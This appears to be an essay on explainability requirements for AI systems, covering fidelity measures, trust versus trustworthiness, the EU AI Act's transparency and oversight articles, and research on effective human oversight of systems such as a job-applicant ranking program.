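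Existing explanation techniques can also be comprehensible but have low fidelity. LIME, a common method for explaining machine-learning models, examines how changes to the input affect the output, without looking inside the model. Speith cites studies by its inventors in which people understood its explanations, and later work that found many implementations gave unstable and inaccurate ones. He rates LIME positively for comprehensibility and very negatively for fidelity. He acknowledges that his ratings rest mostly on theoretical argument, but they are a good reason not to infer one quality from the other.

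Fidelity needs a separate test. The employer could delete the stated main reason from the applicant's file, run the program again, and check that her position changes more than when it deletes anything else. This would catch the false explanation about work experience, but it could also reject a true explanation. If an applicant lacks two qualifications and either gap is enough to put her last, adding one of them to her file would not change her position.

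Other measures of fidelity also miss some faults, and they can contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that this can happen with three criteria for explanations that give each input a number for its importance. One criterion compares all the numbers with the drop in the model's score when single inputs are removed, while the other two consider only the inputs ranked most important. For each pair of criteria, the paper gives two explanations of the same output that the criteria rank in opposite orders. The requirement therefore has to name the measure in advance, because a supplier free to choose it after the test could choose one that favours its product. There are many candidates. In a talk at Schloss Dagstuhl, Speith reported nearly 250 properties, drawn from 160 publications, that researchers had proposed for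 evaluating explainable AI.

Leue and colleagues, writing in August 2026, go further and make correctness part of the definition. For them, an explanation has to consist of provably correct information that measurably helps a representative of the target group understand. This is one of the changes that follow from their nine general requirements for systems that explain themselves or other systems:

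1. The system has the means to produce an explanation.
2. The explanation contributes to understanding.
3. Its presentation is comprehensible to the target group.
4. Its content is interpretable by the target group.
5. It follows from provably correct models of the system and its context.
6. It is both correct and measurably helpful.
7. Its timing is adaptable.
8. Its scope is adaptable, from a single event to the system as a whole.
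9. Models of the user, the context, the system and the explanation are possible.

The list is useful as a reminder of what a project might forget, and its fifth and sixth entries would rule out the false explanation about work experience. It is less useful as a set of requirements to copy into a contract. "Measurably" has no number, so the employer would still have to choose a threshold such as 80%. Provable correctness is realistic for a program that adds up points by fixed rules, but much harder for one that has learned its ranking from past decisions. Leue and colleagues concede that models of the context are always idealised. The demand for adaptable timing also seems too strong for simple systems, since a program that always gives the right explanation at the right moment doesn't need to vary its timing.

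Sterz, Baum, Lauber-Rönsberg and Hermanns checked their nine requirements against two scenarios they devised about a traffic management system. In one, the system tells a passenger in a self-driving car why the car is changing its route. In the other, it guides the driver of an emergency vehicle through a junction. The scenarios show that the requirements fit together and have a plausible use. No passenger or driver took part, so the scenarios provide no evidence that a system built to meet the requirements would be easier to understand.

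### A trial at Daimler Truck

Most of this research deals with one step at a time, but Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, followed eight practitioners at the lorry manufacturer Daimler Truck through every step. The participants, mostly engineers, thought aloud as they worked on explainability requirements for a real driver-assistance feature, Active Side Guard Assist. They gathered requirements by interview, brainstorming or task analysis, wrote them down using one of three established techniques, and checked them through walkthroughs, structured feedback or a comparison with the regulations.

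The first problem was that participants understood the word "explanation" differently depending on their role, and this vagueness persisted through the last session. In the brainstorming sessions, they drifted towards performance and safety, which were familiar and easier to measure. When they wrote the requirements in structured sentences, they were unsure how to make them testable. During the final checks, they often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether an explanation would help anyone understand the system.

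These are preliminary results from eight people at one company. The study also did not compare the results with those for another quality, such as usability, so some of the difficulties may be common to all non-functional requirements. Still, the participants knew the feature and most had several years of experience, so they are unlikely to have simply been careless. Specifying the target group, the explanandum and the context at the outset might have prevented some of their confusion, but the study tested established techniques and did not test this approach. Habiba and colleagues now plan to develop a framework for the whole process and have the same practitioners evaluate it, but neither step includes asking lorry drivers whether they understand what the assistant is doing.

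## Why perspicuity is required: trust, law and human oversight

Comprehension tests and fidelity checks cost money, so a customer needs a reason to ask for them. The usual reasons are that people trust a system more if they understand it, that the law demands perspicuity, and that somebody has to supervise the system. For any of these purposes, perspicuity might be necessary, sufficient, or only one of several things that help.

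### Trust

Many researchers assume that explanations make people trust a system. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, the other RE4ES workshop paper that Sterz co-wrote. They quote a dozen publications that make the assumption and argue that the evidence is too mixed to support it. In some of the experiments they review, explanations increased trust, in others they had no effect, and in one, too much information reduced it.

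An explanation can fail to raise trust because the person already trusts the system completely or lacks the expertise to follow it. It may also reveal that something is wrong with the system, in which case a loss of trust is desirable.

Kästner and colleagues conclude that engineers should aim primarily for trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude that a person has towards a system, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system, though one they define relative to a person and a context. For a given person and context, a system has this property exactly when two conditions hold:

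- (a) the system works properly in that context, and
- (b) should the person come to believe (a), her belief would be justified.

"Works properly" is deliberately vague and covers more than the written requirements. A hiring program has to be fair to count as working properly, even if nobody specified fairness. Because of condition (b), a system can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. A program for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who has no insight into how it works.

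Ideally, a system is trustworthy and people trust it, but either can occur without the other. A judge may rely on a program that is in fact racist, and an elderly driver may distrust a navigation device that he knows to be reliable. Kästner and colleagues give three arguments for putting trustworthiness before trust. Designers have more control over trustworthiness, since trust depends heavily on advertising, earlier experience and the opinions of friends. An untrustworthy program in a courtroom is also more likely to cause harm than a trustworthy one, whether or not anyone trusts it. And people may stop trusting a faulty system when it fails, while they can come to trust a trustworthy one over time. The courtroom argument is less convincing than the other two and seems overstated, because a program has little effect, good or bad, if the judge ignores it.

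Explanations matter for condition (b) because an accurate explanation can help a person understand the system, and this understanding can justify her belief that it works properly. But explanations contribute nothing directly to condition (a). For example, a program that ranks applicants by skin colour and displays this as the reason for the ranking is perspicuous but untrustworthy.

Explanations are also not the only way to satisfy condition (b). Most people who step into a lift are justified in believing that it works, because inspectors check lifts and accidents are rare. Perspicuity therefore helps make a system trustworthy, but it is neither sufficient nor always necessary. It matters most where a good record is hard to observe. A rejected applicant sees only her own result, and even if a hundred employers were satisfied with the ranking program, that would not show that it had ranked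 her fairly.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, have since pooled the results of 90 studies. They estimate the correlation between explainability and trust at 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). A correlation of this size accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the relation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results, but it is weak on the scale they use, where moderate correlations start at 0.3.

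The studies' results also vary widely around the average. About 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies, not chance. The spread that Atf and Lewis report implies a true correlation close to zero in some settings and as high as about 0.37 in others. One study they discuss suggests that who made a tool may also matter. Residents of a district in Vienna helped develop a tool that showed them their carbon footprints. They appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool largely because researchers, not a company, had made it.

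Someone who only wants people to trust a product therefore has a weak reason to make it perspicuous. The meta-analysis is less informative about trustworthiness, because a study in which people came to trust a bad system would raise the correlation as much as one in which they came to trust a good system.

### The AI Act

A manufacturer legally required to make its product understandable must do so regardless of the effect on trust. The European Union's 2024 AI Act imposes such duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including software that sorts job applications. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives opacity as one reason for it. People often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for instance in hiring.

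The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. For the program that ranks job applicants, the provider would be a software company and the deployer would be the employer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, the provider must make the operation of a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that deployers can understand, including information on the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks.

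Article 14 of the European Commission's proposed AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

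These articles fill only some of the gaps in the definition of explainability. The table also includes Article 86, which gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation.

| Provision | Who must understand | What they must understand | What engineers still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | the deployer | the system's output and the instructions | which of the deployer's staff, and how much transparency is "sufficient" |
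| Article 14 | the people in charge of oversight | the system's capacities, limitations and output | how well they must understand, and which measures are "appropriate and proportionate" |
| Article 86 | the person affected | the system's role in the decision | what the provider must build so that the deployer can explain it |

An employer is usually a company, and a company understands a ranking only if someone who works there does. A display that satisfies the company's statistician might be useless to a reviewer who has two minutes for each file. Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" but specifies neither. It also requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities for explaining its output. Evidently a provider must describe such a capability if the system has one, but this wording alone does not clearly require the provider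 to build one.

Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg, Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, call the requirements for high-risk systems "very broad" and expect programmers to have difficulty with them. They suggest that Article 86, though addressed to deployers, may indirectly oblige providers to make an explanation possible, since an employer can hardly explain a ranking if the program gives no information about how it was produced. They add that it is very unclear what the article will mean for developers.

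The Act also leaves out many systems that people might want to understand. Hermanns and colleagues read its definition of AI as excluding systems that only apply rules written by people, however complex or risky. On this reading, the Act would cover a program that learned to rank applicants from past hiring decisions, but not one that added up points by fixed rules. Civil aviation and motor vehicles have their own legislation, so the Act does not directly govern self-driving cars. Several examples CPEC often uses, including the Uber crash, the Boeing 737 MAX and diesel exhaust software, come from industries governed largely by other rules rather than by Articles 13 and 14.

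Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They will cover a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer's ranking program that went on sale in November 2027 could remain exempt from both articles as long as its maker did not significantly change the design.

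The standards are supposed to turn the broad wording into something an engineer can build and check. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one published for this purpose in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), by the German engineering association VDE, describes a forthcoming standard, EN 18229-1, that is meant to translate the oversight duties into engineering measures.

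The law will require some degree of perspicuity for high-risk systems. Providers must also meet requirements on risk management, training data, accuracy and cybersecurity. Until more standards appear, a company that writes its own perspicuity requirements has to supply most of the detail, and a court may later find that it chose the wrong reader or the wrong threshold.

### Human oversight

The AI Act requires transparency largely so that people can use and supervise systems properly. CPEC's project on law and societal risk, which has run since 2023, also aims to support supervision. According to *Perspicuity and Societal Risk*, the project record published by its funder, the DFG, lawyers and psychologists are working with computer scientists to find out how people must design, regulate and use systems, with respect to perspicuity, to make effective human oversight possible. They study supervision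 while a system is running and inspection afterwards, and they want to produce guidelines for the centre and advice for policymakers.

CERTAIN's *Perspicuity and Societal Risk*, another description of the project, suggests a closer connection between perspicuity and oversight. It refers to systems that ensure perspicuity, "thereby enabling effective human oversight". If this means that perspicuity is enough for effective oversight, the researchers' own work contradicts it.

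In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. The paper's seven authors include all four who proposed perspicuity requirements in 2021. On the paper's account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, and a button that does not work gives them only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Someone overseeing a program that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the provider.

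A human overseer has epistemic access when she knows enough about the situation in which she has to decide. She must know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. Her knowledge can have gaps, as long as it is enough to reduce the risk.

A person has self-control if she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. She can lose it through lack of sleep or because her job is monotonous. Supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, for example, might be so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

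An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist overseeing a university admissions program could understand the program perfectly and use his authority to overrule it whenever it ranked people of colour highly.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so they summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They admit that words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague, but argue that the vagueness is justified because different systems need different degrees of oversight. They do not try to settle how much is enough in a given case, a difficulty their account shares with the AI Act.

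Perspicuity bears mainly on epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight and mark which of the four conditions each one usually affects. "System understandability", which includes explanations, transparent algorithms, what-if analyses and log files, affects only epistemic access, while training can contribute to all four conditions. Fourteen of the 16 factors affect epistemic access, including expertise, tiredness and time pressure, so an understandable system does not guarantee even epistemic access. The list is based on argument and earlier research, and Sterz and colleagues note that some links depend on context and need empirical study.

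Even if the ranking program gave the reviewer a true and clear explanation, oversight would fail if the employer's software sent out the rejections before she could object, or if she had been reading files for nine hours. It might also fail if her manager judged her only by how many highly ranked candidates she invited. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which one person must both pick the best candidates and guard against unfairness. That person cannot fully do both if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable.

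Some oversight requires very little perspicuity. A worker who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague can hit the stop button without knowing why the arm moved. But a reviewer who suspects discrimination needs access to the reasons for a ranking, or at least to enough rankings to find a pattern, because a fair ranking can look the same as an unfair one. Perspicuity is therefore helpful for oversight in general, but necessary only when the risk does not show in the system's behaviour.

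Article 14 matches most of this account. Its requirements for understanding correspond to epistemic access, and the powers to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control. Fitting intentions have no direct counterpart, though fines give people a motive to behave well. The provider cannot ensure all of this through the system's design. Under Article 26, which Mishcon's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces, the employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

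### Unwarranted confidence

Explanations might also make oversight worse by giving people confidence in a system that does not deserve it. But on Kästner and colleagues' account of trustworthiness, the judge's trust in a racist program is unwarranted because the program does not work properly, and an accurate explanation that she understood would give her a reason to stop trusting it.

The reply depends on the word "accurate". Kästner and colleagues use an internalist notion of justification, which means, roughly, that whether a belief is justified depends on what is accessible to the person who holds it. A reviewer with no reason to doubt a plausible but false explanation could then be justified in believing that the program works properly. If the program does happen to work, it would count as trustworthy to her under their definition, even though her belief rests on a false explanation.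 Condition (b) therefore does not replace a separate test of fidelity.

They also present their claim as an epistemological one about what people would be justified in believing. It does not predict what people will believe, and evidence on that is limited. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Ayoub and colleagues in which explanations increased participants' trust in a model's predictions about claims, and did so more for false claims than for true ones. Atf and Lewis warn that explanations may lead people to rely on incorrect information, but if the model had correctly labelled a claim as false, trusting it more was the right response.

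Research on automation bias gives more cause for concern, because people tend to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking at the evidence themselves, especially when the system has been reliable. Sterz and colleagues also discuss anchoring, in which a judge who first sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to consider him dangerous. An explanation shown with the score, even an accurate one, could plausibly strengthen this effect by directing the judge's attention to the facts that support the score. Making people think about a case for a while before they decide seems to reduce anchoring, although they then like the system less. Another option is to withhold the system's output until they have formed their own opinion.

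This suggests changing the requirement that the program show the human reviewer its main reason as soon as she opens a file. It could instead wait until she has recorded her own assessment. The test should change too, because reviewers can identify the main reason for a ranking without noticing that the reason is bad. The employer could include some rankings it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers overrule. If they accept the wrong rankings as readily as the right ones, the explanations are not helping them oversee the program.
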